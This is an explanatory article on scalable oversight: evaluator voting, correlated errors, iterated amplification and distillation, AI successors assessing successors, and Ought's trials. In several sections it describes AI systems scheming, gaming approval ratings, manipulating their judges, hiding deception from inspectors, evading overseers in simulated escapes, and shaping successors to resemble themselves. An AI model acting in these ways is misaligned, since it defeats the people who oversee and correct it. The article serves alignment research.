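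Majority voting makes the weakest-link rule usable for long arguments, but it makes an accepted argument only slightly more likely to be sound. If half of the arguments are sound, the share of accepted arguments that are sound rises from 70% to 76%. For a ten-step argument, rejecting a step after two objections is probably better, since it still accepts 80% of sound arguments, and 92% of the arguments it accepts are sound. A hundred-step argument needs evaluators who each raise fewer false alarms.

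Majority voting catches fewer flaws than a single evaluator would if each evaluator misses most flaws. If five evaluators each catch 30% of flaws independently, their majority vote catches only 16%. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, found that voting barely improved proof checking by models, whose main weakness was overlooking errors. They instead checked the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and rejected the proof if any check found a flaw. On 1,000 graded competition solutions, GPT-5 mini's detection rate rose from about 66% to 82%, while the share of correct solutions it accepted fell from 92% to 85%.

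Some of those apparent false alarms were real errors. Huang and colleagues looked at 20 solutions that human graders had marked correct and GPT-5 had rejected. Nine had a serious error that the graders had missed, and nine had a minor one. Only two of GPT-5's objections were baseless, compared with 18 out of 20 for a much smaller model. Rejecting a solution on a single objection is therefore reasonable when the checker is strong, but with a weak checker it discards too many correct solutions.

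Ought's evaluators gave probabilities rather than votes, and Ought combined these by taking a percentile. For example, the 25th percentile of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% is 17.5%. A low percentile gives more weight to the doubters, much like a rule that rejects a step after one or two objections. Ought's results depended heavily on which percentile it used.

### A million steps without an error

Voting on each step can work over very long chains. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used it on the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Models that tried to write the whole solution at once had failed with far fewer disks.

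Meyerson and colleagues had separate copies of GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, choose each move. Each copy saw only the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position. A program collected answers until one led every other by three votes, then played that move. Every move it played was correct.

The mathematics explains why such a small lead was enough. Suppose the model gives the right answer with probability p and otherwise always gives the same wrong one. If an answer needs a lead of k votes, the right answer wins with probability

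pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

If the model is wrong once in a thousand moves, a million moves would contain about a thousand mistakes. Requiring a lead of three votes reduces the error rate to about one in a billion per move, so the whole solution is correct about 99.9% of the time. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, which keeps the amount of computation manageable.

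The task was unusually well suited to voting. Meyerson and colleagues knew in advance how to split it, and their strategy determined the right move in every position, so they could check each step. Copies that agreed gave identical answers, which let the program count votes. The copies also rarely made the same mistake. In two test runs on 10,000 positions, the model never got the same position wrong both times.

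Some votes did share mistakes. Very long or badly formatted replies often signaled confusion, so the program discarded them, which reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. One move still took 18 votes to decide. In the wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues reproduce for that move, the model mistook the bottom disk on a peg for the top one.

They say the experiment tests carrying out a plan, not coming up with one, and they leave open which important problems people can split this finely. In a preliminary experiment on multiplying large numbers, the models also chose how to divide the task. The models got all the five-digit problems right and about 95% of the six-digit ones. But multiplication has a single right answer. Nobody could have written a strategy for the evaluator of step 4 to work out how much three years of bus data show about the next ten.

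### When evaluators make the same mistakes

Models asked to judge ordinary claims often make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. This is close to what an evaluator does when judging a step. Kohli then estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth, using the formula

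k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the answer is 2.2. However many similar models joined the panel, it would never be worth more than 2.6 votes. All nine models agreed on about a third of the questions, and they were wrong on 9.1% of those, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

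By the same formula, five such models are worth about two votes, so the table's figures for five evaluators are much too optimistic for them. Weighting the votes more cleverly hardly helped. Kohli counted the answer most of 100 people had given as correct, so some of the models' "errors" may be reasonable disagreements. But even on questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were worth only 2.7 votes. Kohli estimates that ten people would be worth between four and six.

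Kohli's panel included models as old as GPT-4o, but better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to have more strongly correlated errors, as do models from the same developer.

Mixing developers helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two evaluators accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, both accept the same one with probability

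p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Two evaluators that accept 10% and 5% of false claims will both accept 0.5% of them if their errors are independent, but that share can be as high as 5% if they are not. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models, using simple classifiers that read each model's internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families rather than the same one cut the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly. The evaluators' error rates matter too, so replacing an accurate evaluator with a less accurate one for the sake of variety can make the combined verdict less accurate.

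Checking whether evaluators contradict themselves can reveal some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Each evaluator judges a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72", and anyone who accepts both has made a mistake. The test misses evaluators who are consistently wrong, which is the more worrying case when an argument is persuasive.

Comparing evaluators in pairs can also underestimate how often they all fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that all the models in a group failed on the same 5.2% of a set of maths problems, about two and a half times the share predicted from pairwise correlations. No method of choosing among the models' answers could have solved those problems. But on a set of graduate-level science questions, every question was answered correctly by at least one model.

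### Contested steps and shared assumptions

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute have two objections to existing oversight protocols, including iterated amplification. One is that these protocols assume a person can answer each subquestion clearly and correctly. The researchers want to know whether a new AI agent is scheming, or covertly pursuing a hidden objective. But experts may disagree about a subquestion such as how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model reveals about the new agent.

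Voting can't reliably settle a question that most experts get wrong. If 60% of experts share a mistaken view, the majority of a random panel of five will be wrong about 68% of the time, and the majority of a panel of 101 about 98% of the time. More votes give a better estimate of what most experts believe, which helps only if most of them are right.

Their other objection is that the answers may not be independent. Suppose an AI agent has written ten papers, each with evidence that its successor is not scheming. If we treat the papers as independent, they make scheming look very unlikely. But all ten might rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave, and if that theory is wrong, the evidence in all ten fails.

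Bowkis and colleagues give no figures, but an invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that before anyone reads the papers, the probability that the successor is scheming is 20%. Each paper reports a test that the successor passed. An agent that is not scheming passes each test 80% of the time. A scheming agent passes 40% of the time if the theory is right, but 80% of the time if it is wrong, because the tests then don't detect scheming. The theory has a 10% chance of being wrong.

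A scheming agent therefore passes any one test 44% of the time (0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 80%). Someone who treats the papers as independent will calculate that ten passes are about 395 times as likely from an agent that is not scheming ((0.80/0.44)¹⁰). Their estimate of the chance of scheming then falls from 20% to about 1 in 1,600.

But the theory is either right for all ten papers or wrong for all of them. A scheming agent therefore passes all ten tests with probability 0.9 × 0.4¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.8¹⁰, or about 1.1%. For an agent that is not scheming, the probability is 0.8¹⁰, or about 10.7%. That is only about 10 times as high, so after ten passes the chance that the agent is scheming is still about 1 in 40.

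Another hundred papers based on the same theory would barely change that figure. Checking the theory would be far more useful. If new evidence reduced the chance that it was wrong from 10% to 1%, the same ten papers would bring the chance of scheming down to about 1 in 370.

Shared doubts have the opposite effect in a chain of steps that must all hold. Multiplying the steps' probabilities makes the chain look weaker than it is, because steps that tend to fail together leave more cases in which none fails. The ten papers, by contrast, are meant to back each other up, which they can't do if they all fail for the same reason. Whoever combines the answers has to know whether the parts of the argument must all hold or are meant to back each other up.

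The combined verdict can be wrong even if every evaluator judged their own paper correctly. Ten evaluators could each correctly report a 10% chance that the theory behind their paper was wrong, but the numbers alone don't show whether they share one doubt or have ten separate ones. The evaluators would also have to name the assumptions behind their answers, so that someone could judge a shared theory once, separately from the papers.

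This works only for assumptions that somebody has noticed. Bowkis and colleagues point out that AI researchers built from the same model may share blind spots, and so may the people who review their work. The pattern of shared errors can also change suddenly. If the new agent learned to manipulate its own training, every paper that had assumed it couldn't would fail at once. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using Bayesian belief networks, diagrams of how uncertainties depend on one another, as engineers do when they write safety cases. They also propose having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people could check properly. A second agent would test the condensed version by trying to predict the original conclusions from it.

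They conclude that existing protocols cannot satisfactorily combine answers that are both uncertain and correlated. This is clearly true of the weakest-link rule and simple multiplication, but less clearly true of iterated amplification, in which a person combines the answers and can ask further questions, including whether the ten papers share an assumption. However, she would have to think to ask this, and ten favourable reports give her little reason to ask it.

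## Training a model on the combined judgement

Judging arguments in parts is slow. To compare a thousand transit plans, the city would need thousands of separate verdicts, and someone would have to combine them for every plan. Distillation avoids this by training one model to give the combined verdict directly. In 2018, Christiano and colleagues merged amplification and distillation into a single training process and tested it on five small computing problems.

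### The algorithm

The process starts with an expert, H, and an untrained model, X. Amplifyᴴ(X) stands for the expert working with several copies of X. To answer a question Q, the expert asks X a fixed number of subquestions, k, reading each answer before asking the next. The expert then gives a final answer, A. X learns to predict A from Q, without seeing the subquestions.

X needs many more examples than a person could produce, so a second model, H′, learns to stand in for the expert. It trains on transcripts of the expert's work, each of which has the form

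τ = (Q, Q₁, A₁, …, Qₖ, Aₖ, A).

H′ learns to predict which subquestion the expert would ask next and what final answer the expert would give. This should take much less data than learning to solve the whole problem, because X answers the subquestions.

Four processes run in parallel:

1. The expert answers some questions with X's help, and the program records every decision.
2. H′ trains on these transcripts.
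3. H′ takes the expert's place and answers many more questions with X's help.
4. X trains on the questions and final answers that H′ and X have produced together.

H′ has to keep training while X trains, because X's answers change as X improves and H′ must learn how the expert would respond to the new ones.

At first X answers at random, but the expert can answer the easiest questions alone, and X learns to imitate those answers. The expert can then answer slightly harder questions by splitting them into easy ones for X, and X learns to answer these harder questions directly too. At each point the expert and several copies of X do a little better together than X does alone, so X always has something to learn. X can improve even if ten copies do only 10% better than one.

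Christiano had described a similar cycle in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017). AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays Go, has a network that quickly suggests moves. It uses these suggestions to guide a slower search of 1,600 steps, then trains the network to predict which move the search will choose. A better network improves the search, which gives the network a better target. In iterated amplification, the expert's way of splitting questions replaces the search.

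One big difference from AlphaGo Zero is that iterated amplification has no external score. A game of Go ends with a winner even if both sides play badly, so AlphaGo Zero always gets some information from outside its own judgement. In iterated amplification, what counts as a good answer depends entirely on how the expert combines the subanswers. In the discussion of Christiano's essay, one participant conceded that AlphaGo Zero was more likely to be stable for this reason, and gave this as part of the motivation for the 2018 experiments.

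### Who sees the whole problem

Many questions are about a large body of material, which Christiano and colleagues call the context. For the transit plan, this would be all hundred pages. Neither the expert nor H′ receives the whole context. They can only look up isolated facts through "primitive questions", which always get a correct answer immediately. X processes the whole context once and then answers many questions about it, which made training about ten times faster.

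X could therefore detect things that no evaluator could. In the transit tree, for example, it could connect the reopened bus routes with the distant stops. But X learns to predict the team's answer, and seeing everything makes that easier. If the team missed the connection, training would count X's better answer as a mistake.

X also doesn't have to reach those answers the same way. Each training example uses only one round of splitting, and X never has to show the steps, so it may learn shortcuts that treat the problem as a whole. Christiano and colleagues thought this flexibility was important, because solving a problem in separate pieces can be very inefficient. But the finished model gives a verdict without the tree that would have let someone check it.

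### A permutation worked by hand

The simplest of the five problems involves permutations. A permutation σ is a rule that rearranges a set of numbers, such as this one:

| x | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ(x) | 3 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 2 | 8 | 1 | 4 |

Applying σ to 1 gives 3, and applying it again gives 5. The question is where a number ends up after many applications. For example, σ¹³(1) is the result of starting at 1 and applying σ thirteen times.

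H splits these questions by halving the number of applications:

σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x))

σ²ᵏ⁺¹(x) = σ(σᵏ(σᵏ(x)))

Since 13 is twice 6 plus 1, H finds σ¹³(1) in three moves:

1. H asks X for σ⁶(1), and X answers 3.
2. H asks X for σ⁶(3), and X answers 5.
3. H looks up σ(5) in the table and gets 2, which is the final answer.

H looked at only one entry in the table. X could already answer questions about σ⁶ because it had learned to in the same way, from pairs of questions about σ³, which need only three look-ups each. Once X has trained on enough answers like this one, it can give σ¹³(1) directly, and H can use it to work out σ²⁶ and σ²⁷.

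X might also find a quicker method. Starting from 1, repeated applications give 3, 5, 2, 7 and then 1 again, so the values repeat every five applications. Thirteen applications therefore give the same result as three. H's rule doesn't use cycles, but X is given the whole table and could learn to use them.

### Results on five small problems

The other four problems also had exact answers and an obvious way to split them:

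| Problem | Typical question | How H splits it | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | Where is x after k applications? | Halve the number of applications | 7,000 |
| Assignments | What is the value of a variable defined by two others? | Find the value of each, then look up the result | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do a function's values add up to over all inputs that match a pattern? | Fill in the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the results | 10,000 |
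| Union find | Which label belongs to the group containing x? | Find a point on the way to the labelled one, and ask about that | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is it from x to y? | Find the first stop on the way, and ask about the distance from there | 24,000 |

Training began with problems of size 8 and worked up to size 64. For comparison, Christiano and colleagues also trained models in the ordinary way, by giving them the correct answers. Iterated amplification solved all five problems and was at most slightly slower than ordinary training.

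Ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers, while iterated amplification needed only 6,000 to 24,000 calls to H. This reduced expert effort but not computation, since X still trained on a huge number of answers that H′ and X generated. Producing each answer meant calling both models three to ten times, and X then trained on that answer about ten times. Producing an answer therefore took about as much computation as training on it, which roughly doubled the total computation per question.

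The shortest-path problem shows how H can improve X's answers without knowing the right one. To find the first stop on the way from x to y, H asks X for a suggestion, then gets a second candidate by asking X again or picking a random neighbour of x. H checks that both candidates are next to x and keeps the one closer to y. X's suggestions are no better than random neighbours at first, but they improve as X learns from the candidates H keeps.

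The main limitation is that H was a short, hand-written program that always split the question correctly, rather than a person. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't show whether people can split interesting real tasks, or whether a model could learn people's messier ways of splitting them. They also chose the training questions so that every subquestion would come up reasonably often. For the transit plan, someone would have to guess in advance which subquestions the experts would ask. The experiments do show that training can be stable without an outside score if a reliable way of splitting the problem already exists.

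### Imitating the team or earning its approval

In these experiments, X learned by imitating the amplified system's answers. It could also learn by reinforcement learning, in which X proposes an answer, the amplified system rates it, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The 2018 paper predicted that many important applications would work this way. In a 2019 discussion, Christiano said that he usually had reinforcement learning in mind for the distillation step.

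Saunders (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework*, sets out what a single update would look like. X produces an answer, and the amplified system responds to the question "How good is this answer?" with a score. Training then changes X's parameters in the direction

score × ∇ log p(answer),

where p(answer) is the probability X gave to that answer, and ∇ log p(answer) is the change that increases this probability fastest. A good answer gets a large push and a bad one a small push or none. In imitation there is no score, and the push is always towards the answer that the amplified system gave.

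One reason to train X with rewards is that it can learn which mistakes matter. As the amplified system improves, X may become unable to copy it perfectly, and a close copy can be useless. For example, a model might reproduce every word of a verdict on the transit plan except the "not" in "the forecast is not credible". It would score very well as an imitation, but a judge rating the answer would mark it as wrong.

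Evaluating an answer is also often easier than producing one. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, points out that a model trained on approval could therefore offer ideas that no person would have thought of. An imitator can't easily do this, because its targets all come from people and earlier copies of itself. If groups of people passing notes can't reproduce a flash of insight, a model that imitates them probably can't either.

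But training on approval also encourages answers that only sound good. Hubinger notes that this problem would be obvious if bad ideas failed quickly. If they took years to fail, as a bad ridership forecast would, the method could look much better than it was.

Wei Dai raised a related problem in reply to Saunders. Suppose one answer in a million exploits a weakness in the amplified system and gets a top rating without being any good. Someone who asks X a few questions will probably never see it. But training samples so many answers that they will eventually include this one, and training will then make it more and more likely.

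Saunders agreed, but thought imitation had the same problem if the amplified system searched many candidate answers for the one it rated highest. He suggested that the judge could put more effort into each rating as the number of samples grew, or reject many good answers to be sure of catching the bad ones, but said neither idea had been worked out. Until one has, the judge's worst mistake limits how safe reward training can be, whereas the safety of imitation without a wide search depends more on how the judge usually behaves.

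One defence against manipulation is to have the judge rate a plan before the model carries it out. *Act-based approval-directed agents, for IDA skeptics* (2026) explains why this might work. A model that optimises for high future ratings could get them by brainwashing the judge. If it optimises instead for the judge's current approval, a plan to brainwash the judge would rate very poorly, because the judge has not been brainwashed yet.

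The post's author likes this idea but rejects iterated amplification as a way to achieve it. An advanced system would consider so many plans that training might need billions or trillions of ratings. A learned stand-in would have to give most of them, and its ratings might differ from the person's. It would also be limited by the person's knowledge, so it couldn't rate a plan based on physics that the person had never heard of. Iterated amplification is supposed to overcome this limit by making the judge more capable at each round, but it still needs a stand-in, as the use of H′ shows.

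With unlimited data and a perfect learner, imitation would produce HCH, the endless tree of people described earlier. Approval would produce a more complicated tree that also contains models, each trained to maximise approval from the people and models below it. Hubinger thinks it is much harder to guarantee that this tree would be safe, because each model could be gaming its ratings.

A real imitator is imperfect, however, and might match the team's answers during training while pursuing some other goal. As a safeguard, Hubinger suggests having the amplified system inspect X for deception whenever the training target changes. The inspector should then be at least as strong as the model that X was trained to imitate, though X might still be able to hide deception from it. Developers could also train X on the inspector's verdicts throughout training. This might prevent deception from developing,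 or it might only teach X to pass inspections.

These safeguards could make the method slower than its rivals. In the discussion of Christiano's AlphaGo Zero essay, one commenter called safe distillation the hardest part of the approach. The commenter gave only a 5% chance that a developer using a restricted, safe form of distillation could build human-level AI within twice the time an unrestricted developer would need. This is one person's guess, but speed matters because developers in a hurry may drop a safeguard that delays them by years.

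Saunders was most optimistic about combining imitation with training on rewards. X could first learn sensible habits by imitating people, then use rewards to improve where imitation falls short. He warned that developers would need to limit how far the rewards could move X's behaviour away from what people had shown it.

### How mistakes pass from one round to the next

In the permutation experiment, Christiano and colleagues found that X was always less accurate than the amplified system it was copying. The amplified system was also slightly less accurate at each level of difficulty than X was at the level below, because it needed several correct answers from X. To get σ¹³(1) right, for example, H needs X to answer two questions about σ⁶ correctly.

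An invented example shows how these losses could add up. Suppose X makes a copying mistake in 1% of its answers at every level, and that all mistakes are independent. The amplified system gets σ² and σ³ right every time, because they need only look-ups, so X gets them right 99% of the time. For σ⁴ to σ⁷, two of X's earlier answers must be right and X must copy the result correctly, which happens 0.99³, or 97%, of the time. At level d, X's accuracy is

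0.99^(2ᵈ − 1).

This gives 93% accuracy for σ⁸ to σ¹⁵, 86% for σ¹⁶ to σ³¹, and 73% for σ³² to σ⁶³, so a 1% error rate grows to 27% after five levels.

The real experiments did better than this for several reasons. X kept training on every level at once, so its early mistakes were not permanent. When it got better at σ³, the amplified system's answers about σ⁶ improved, and so did X's targets. The primitive questions supplied correct facts in every round. H also answered "?" when the subanswers were inconsistent or inconclusive, for example if X named a first stop that wasn't next to the starting point. The amplified system used an average of X's recent versions, so a brief drop in X's accuracy had less effect on the targets.

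Distillation can remove mistakes that are scattered at random, because a model that has learned the rule behind most of the answers may give the right answer where its training data had a wrong one. Consistent mistakes are more dangerous because X can learn them as part of the rule. Suppose the experts who judge transit plans tend to trust ten-year forecasts based on three years of data. X will learn to rate such forecasts as credible. When an expert in the next round asks X about a similar housing forecast, X's answer will give the expert another reason to make the same mistake.

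In the 2018 experiments, the problems got larger whenever X correctly predicted at least 85% of the answers in its training data. Those answers came from the amplified system, so the threshold measured X's agreement with that system, not its accuracy. Christiano and colleagues could measure accuracy separately because they knew the true answers. With transit plans, X could agree with the amplified system more and more while both became less accurate, and nothing in the training process would reveal this.

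Training can also leave mistakes uncorrected because a deep tree contains far more possible subquestions than anyone could sample. A wrong answer to one of them may go unnoticed until an important verdict depends on it.

### When each AI generation assesses the next

In the 2018 algorithm, an expert still decides how to split each question. Some newer proposals would remove people from most of the process and have AI systems build and check their own successors. Each version of X would then pass on its reliability and goals to the next, as well as its answers.

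Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, made a proposal of this kind in *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?* (2025). Developers would first build an AI that faithfully simulates an expert doing three months of work. Many copies of it would together build and check a simulation of the same expert doing six months of work. The six-month simulation would help produce a twelve-month version, and so on until the simulations could do decades of research. As in Christiano's bootstrapping, each successor would be only slightly more capable than the one before.

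Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI alignment, asked how this could work if people can't tell good alignment research from bad. He imagined a foundation in 2020 that believes human-level AI will arrive in 2050, mainly because everyone around it believes the same. It holds an essay contest to find out what it is getting wrong, but its judges always give the prize to someone who says there is even less to worry about. A model trained on their decisions would learn to reassure them, and it's hard to see how it would learn to tell them they were wrong.

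Clymer answered that the AI should copy how careful people change their minds when they get new evidence, not the opinions they hold now. This helps if the judges can recognise good reasoning even when they dislike its conclusion. The judges in Yudkowsky's example can't, so the proposal depends on finding better judges for the first generation.

Clymer also considered whether small errors would build up along the chain. He compared the system's good behaviour to a ball in a bowl, which rolls back to the centre after a small push and goes over the edge only after a hard one. Similarly, a group of varied AI systems might notice and repair each other's faults before the next step. He didn't know whether real systems would behave like this. They would have to fail in different ways, and models with the same blind spots would not.

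Another commenter asked what developers should do if they caught a system planning to deceive them. Training it not to have such thoughts might only teach it to hide them. A third suggested using the detector to choose between training methods but never as a training target, much as researchers set aside data to test a model. This would put less pressure on the system to fool the detector, though developers who kept trying methods until one passed could still end up with a system that was merely good at hiding its plans.

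Clymer accepted that his chain of simulations was inefficient and said he had chosen it because it was easy to discuss. He expected developers to train their systems mostly on tasks with checkable answers, with a little scalable oversight at the end, and those systems to train their successors in much the same way. Good behaviour on checkable tasks would then have to carry over to uncheckable ones, including judging whether a successor is safe, which is one of the hardest tasks to check.

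Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* develops the idea of a self-correcting chain under the name "Basin of Good Deference". An AI system is in the basin if it is aligned, wise and competent enough to make its successors better in all three respects, so the first generation would not have to be perfect. The author is fairly confident that something like this basin exists, but is unsure how it works or how hard it is to reach. He puts the chance that the AIs would manage the risks at over 90%, given a good start and perhaps a month's lead over outside dangers. This estimate leaves out much of the difficulty, because the post mostly assumes that developers have already made sure the first systems aren't scheming.

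Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to calculate when a chain of overseers would work. They used Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare their strength. If the overseer has a rating of G and the system trying to evade it has a rating of H, the overseer succeeds with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

Every step must succeed, so the whole chain's chance of success is the product of the chances for its steps. Suppose an overseer has a 50% chance of success against a system 400 points more capable, and that both sides get better at the game at the same rate as their general ability rises. Adding one intermediate model 200 points above the overseer gives each of the two steps a 76% chance and the whole chain 58%. With four steps of 100 points, each step has an 85% chance, but the chain's chance drops to 52%.

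The extra step helps only because this overseer has an advantage over an equally capable opponent. Without that advantage, a single 400-point step would succeed 9% of the time, and two 200-point steps only 6%. Smaller steps make each check easier but add more checks that can fail. Whether bootstrapping is worthwhile therefore depends on whether overseeing is easier than evading at the given task.

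Engels and colleagues measured this in four games played by language models. For a gap of 400 points, they estimated that the best chain would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% at finding hidden flaws in code, and 9.4% in a simulated escape by an AI. The debate result is weaker than it looks, since a judge who guessed would be right half the time. The games were simple, the models were only following instructions to deceive, and nobody ran a whole chain. They also assumed that the steps were independent, but an overseer that has been fooled once may pass the problem on to every later generation.

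*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) notes that models already generate training data for their successors and evaluate unfinished versions of them. It tests whether a model would shape a successor to resemble itself when instructed to do something else. This is a concern because the paper finds that models which regard other systems as further versions of themselves prefer to replicate themselves. Such a model could judge its successor poorly even if it were honest and competent in its other work.

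A successor might also change the standards it uses to choose its own successor. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) therefore argues that safety guarantees for one generation need rechecking once the next generation selects successors. Proofs that goals survive self-modification exist only for idealised agents, and experiments so far cover only short series of updates.

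Redwood's author recommends handing over to AI systems that are only just capable enough to do the work, at about the level of the best human experts. Such systems are less likely to be scheming than stronger ones, and people can still oversee them on many tasks.

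## What trials found when evaluators worked on parts

Iterated amplification can improve a model only if dividing up a problem leads to good judgements. Since 2018, researchers have been testing whether it does, mostly on small tasks with known answers. The most direct test is still Ought's factored evaluation experiment, published in January 2020, which used arguments about film reviews.

### Programming in ten-minute turns

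In an earlier trial, people solved problems rather than judging arguments. Between September and November 2018, 103 volunteers took turns at puzzles from Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming problems that checks answers automatically. Ben Goldhaber and Owain Evans write in *Solving Math Problems by Relay* that each programmer worked on a puzzle for ten minutes, then passed the notes and code to someone who had not seen any of it.

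The volunteer programmers started 40 puzzles and solved four. They spent 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per puzzle. The organisers thought that one of these programmers working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle. So the relay was probably much less efficient than solo work, although some puzzles got far more time than others and nobody ran a proper comparison.

The longest relay went through 41 people and failed, probably in part because of a mistake in a single line of code. Finding the mistake required understanding both the puzzle and the program, and a ten-minute turn wasn't long enough for that. One participant recalled opening ten-page documents and sometimes spending a whole turn reading. That participant made the most progress when somebody had left a task that made sense by itself, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime.

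These programmers were short of time but could look at anything their predecessors had written, whereas Ought's experiments restricted what people could see. Its *What we do and why* (2019) covers several months of tests like Stuhlmüller's demonstration, with one honest expert and one malicious one. Ought had not yet shown that judges with limited information could reliably identify the honest expert, and it had learned that good strategies did not emerge by themselves.

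### Ought's film reviews

In the 2020 experiment, an expert read a Roger Ebert film review and wrote a root claim about it, for example that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then built a claim tree to support the root claim, whether it was true or false. Ought analysed 49 of these trees, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. An average tree had two layers and about four steps.

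The evaluators never saw the review. Someone judging a subclaim read up to 200 characters of quotations supporting it and up to 200 characters of rebuttal, about a sentence or two each. Someone judging the root claim read up to 400 characters of subclaims, plus the rebuttal. Evaluators also explained their answers in writing.

Of the 2,722 judgements, 826 came from people who saw only the root claim. Their median answer was 50% for both true and false claims, and when they had to choose between true and false, they correctly judged 20 of the 51 claims that Ought had originally collected. People could not tell true claims from false ones by reading the claims alone, so any success at telling them apart had to come from the arguments.

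Ought cared most about not accepting false claims, so it looked for the settings that accepted the most true claims while keeping precision, the share of accepted claims that are true, above 80%. For two-layer trees, the best settings accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones. Precision was 0.91, recall (the share of true claims accepted) was 0.42, and accuracy was 0.69.

The result depended heavily on the percentile that Ought used to combine the answers about a step, and on the threshold that the combined answer had to reach. The first row below gives the best settings, and the others are examples that Ought chose to show how much the figures moved:

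| Percentile | Threshold | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 23% | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| 1st | 29% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 25th | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 50th | 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

Rejecting every tree unread would have given an accuracy of 0.51, so the last two settings barely improved on that. The 25th percentile with a threshold of 50% looks like a reasonable choice to make in advance. Using the 1st percentile comes close to giving each evaluator a veto. Evaluators made about 32 judgements on an average two-layer tree, and under the best settings the tree passed only if almost no evaluator rated any step below 23%.

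Ought chose the best settings after seeing the data, which makes them look better than they are. The same search found settings with perfect precision for people who had seen no argument, because those settings accepted only two claims and both happened to be true. The sample is also so small that, even if Ought had fixed the settings beforehand, 10 correct acceptances out of 11 would be compatible with a true precision anywhere from about 59% to nearly 100%.

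Still, it is hard to believe that the evaluators learned nothing from the arguments. When each step is scored at the 25th percentile of its judgements, nine trees for false claims had a step below 25%, compared with one tree for a true claim. Chance would produce a split that lopsided, in that direction, less than 1% of the time. The analysis was exploratory, so this figure probably overstates the evidence too.

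Whether the second layer helped is much less clear. When trees had a single layer, with quotations supporting the root claim directly, 9 of 25 true claims and 2 of 26 false ones were accepted, again with settings fitted afterwards. This differs from the two-layer result by about one tree in each group, and some of the two-layer evaluators had slightly more text to read. Ought concluded that its results did not show whether the two depths differed significantly.

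Someone who judged a single-layer tree saw the entire argument, so comparing the two depths was the closest the experiment came to testing whether splitting an argument is better than judging it whole. The comparison showed no clear difference. Ought did not have anyone judge a complete two-layer tree.

The evaluators also disagreed widely about the same steps. They leaned towards belief, with average answers above 50% for most steps even when the claim was false. Some true claims convinced nearly everyone, but evaluators never rejected a false claim that uniformly. The near-veto may have worked best because, when most people accept a plausible step, the one person who doubts it may be the only one who noticed the error.

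### Why false claims passed and true ones failed

Ought studied the errors made using the 25th percentile and the 50% threshold. It counted nine false claims that passed and 12 true ones that failed, although the precision it gives for these settings implies that only eight false claims passed. Most of the errors had more than one cause.

One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. Two quotations from a review of the film supported it: "activists are rich kids angry at their parents" and "becomes a movie about slumming brats". Anyone who reads only these will probably picture teenagers, but the rest of the review makes it fairly clear that the reviewer was being rude about people in their twenties. One of them, for instance, has graduated from college.

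The evaluators read the quotations in the natural way and did not reason badly, but they had not seen the information that would have changed their minds. The second expert, who wrote the rebuttals, had read that information, but no 200-character quotation settled the activists' ages. Ought found that 300 characters would have been enough in some similar cases, but in others the context was scattered through a review of perhaps 5,000 characters.

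The expert could have dealt with the activists in one sentence of their own words, but the evaluator would then have had to decide whether to believe the expert. Ought suggested that such a rebuttal should come with its own quotations and a rebuttal to it, which means more steps and more evaluators.

In eight of the nine cases, evaluators did not notice that key evidence was missing. One root claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had reached the world even though China had banned the film. The four subclaims were that the reviewer emphasises the film's political statements, emphasises its criticism of Chinese communism, describes its politically charged reception, and is excited that the film is spreading despite the ban. The reviewer was excited by the film's artistic treatment of history, and none of the subclaims links the excitement to the politics, although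 together they seem to establish the root claim.

Here, even if everyone checking the subclaims had been right, the mistake in the top step would have remained. Splitting the argument had shortened the work, but the evaluator of that step still had to hold four statements in mind and notice a connection that nobody had made. Ought also listed overly complex steps as a cause in eight of the nine cases.

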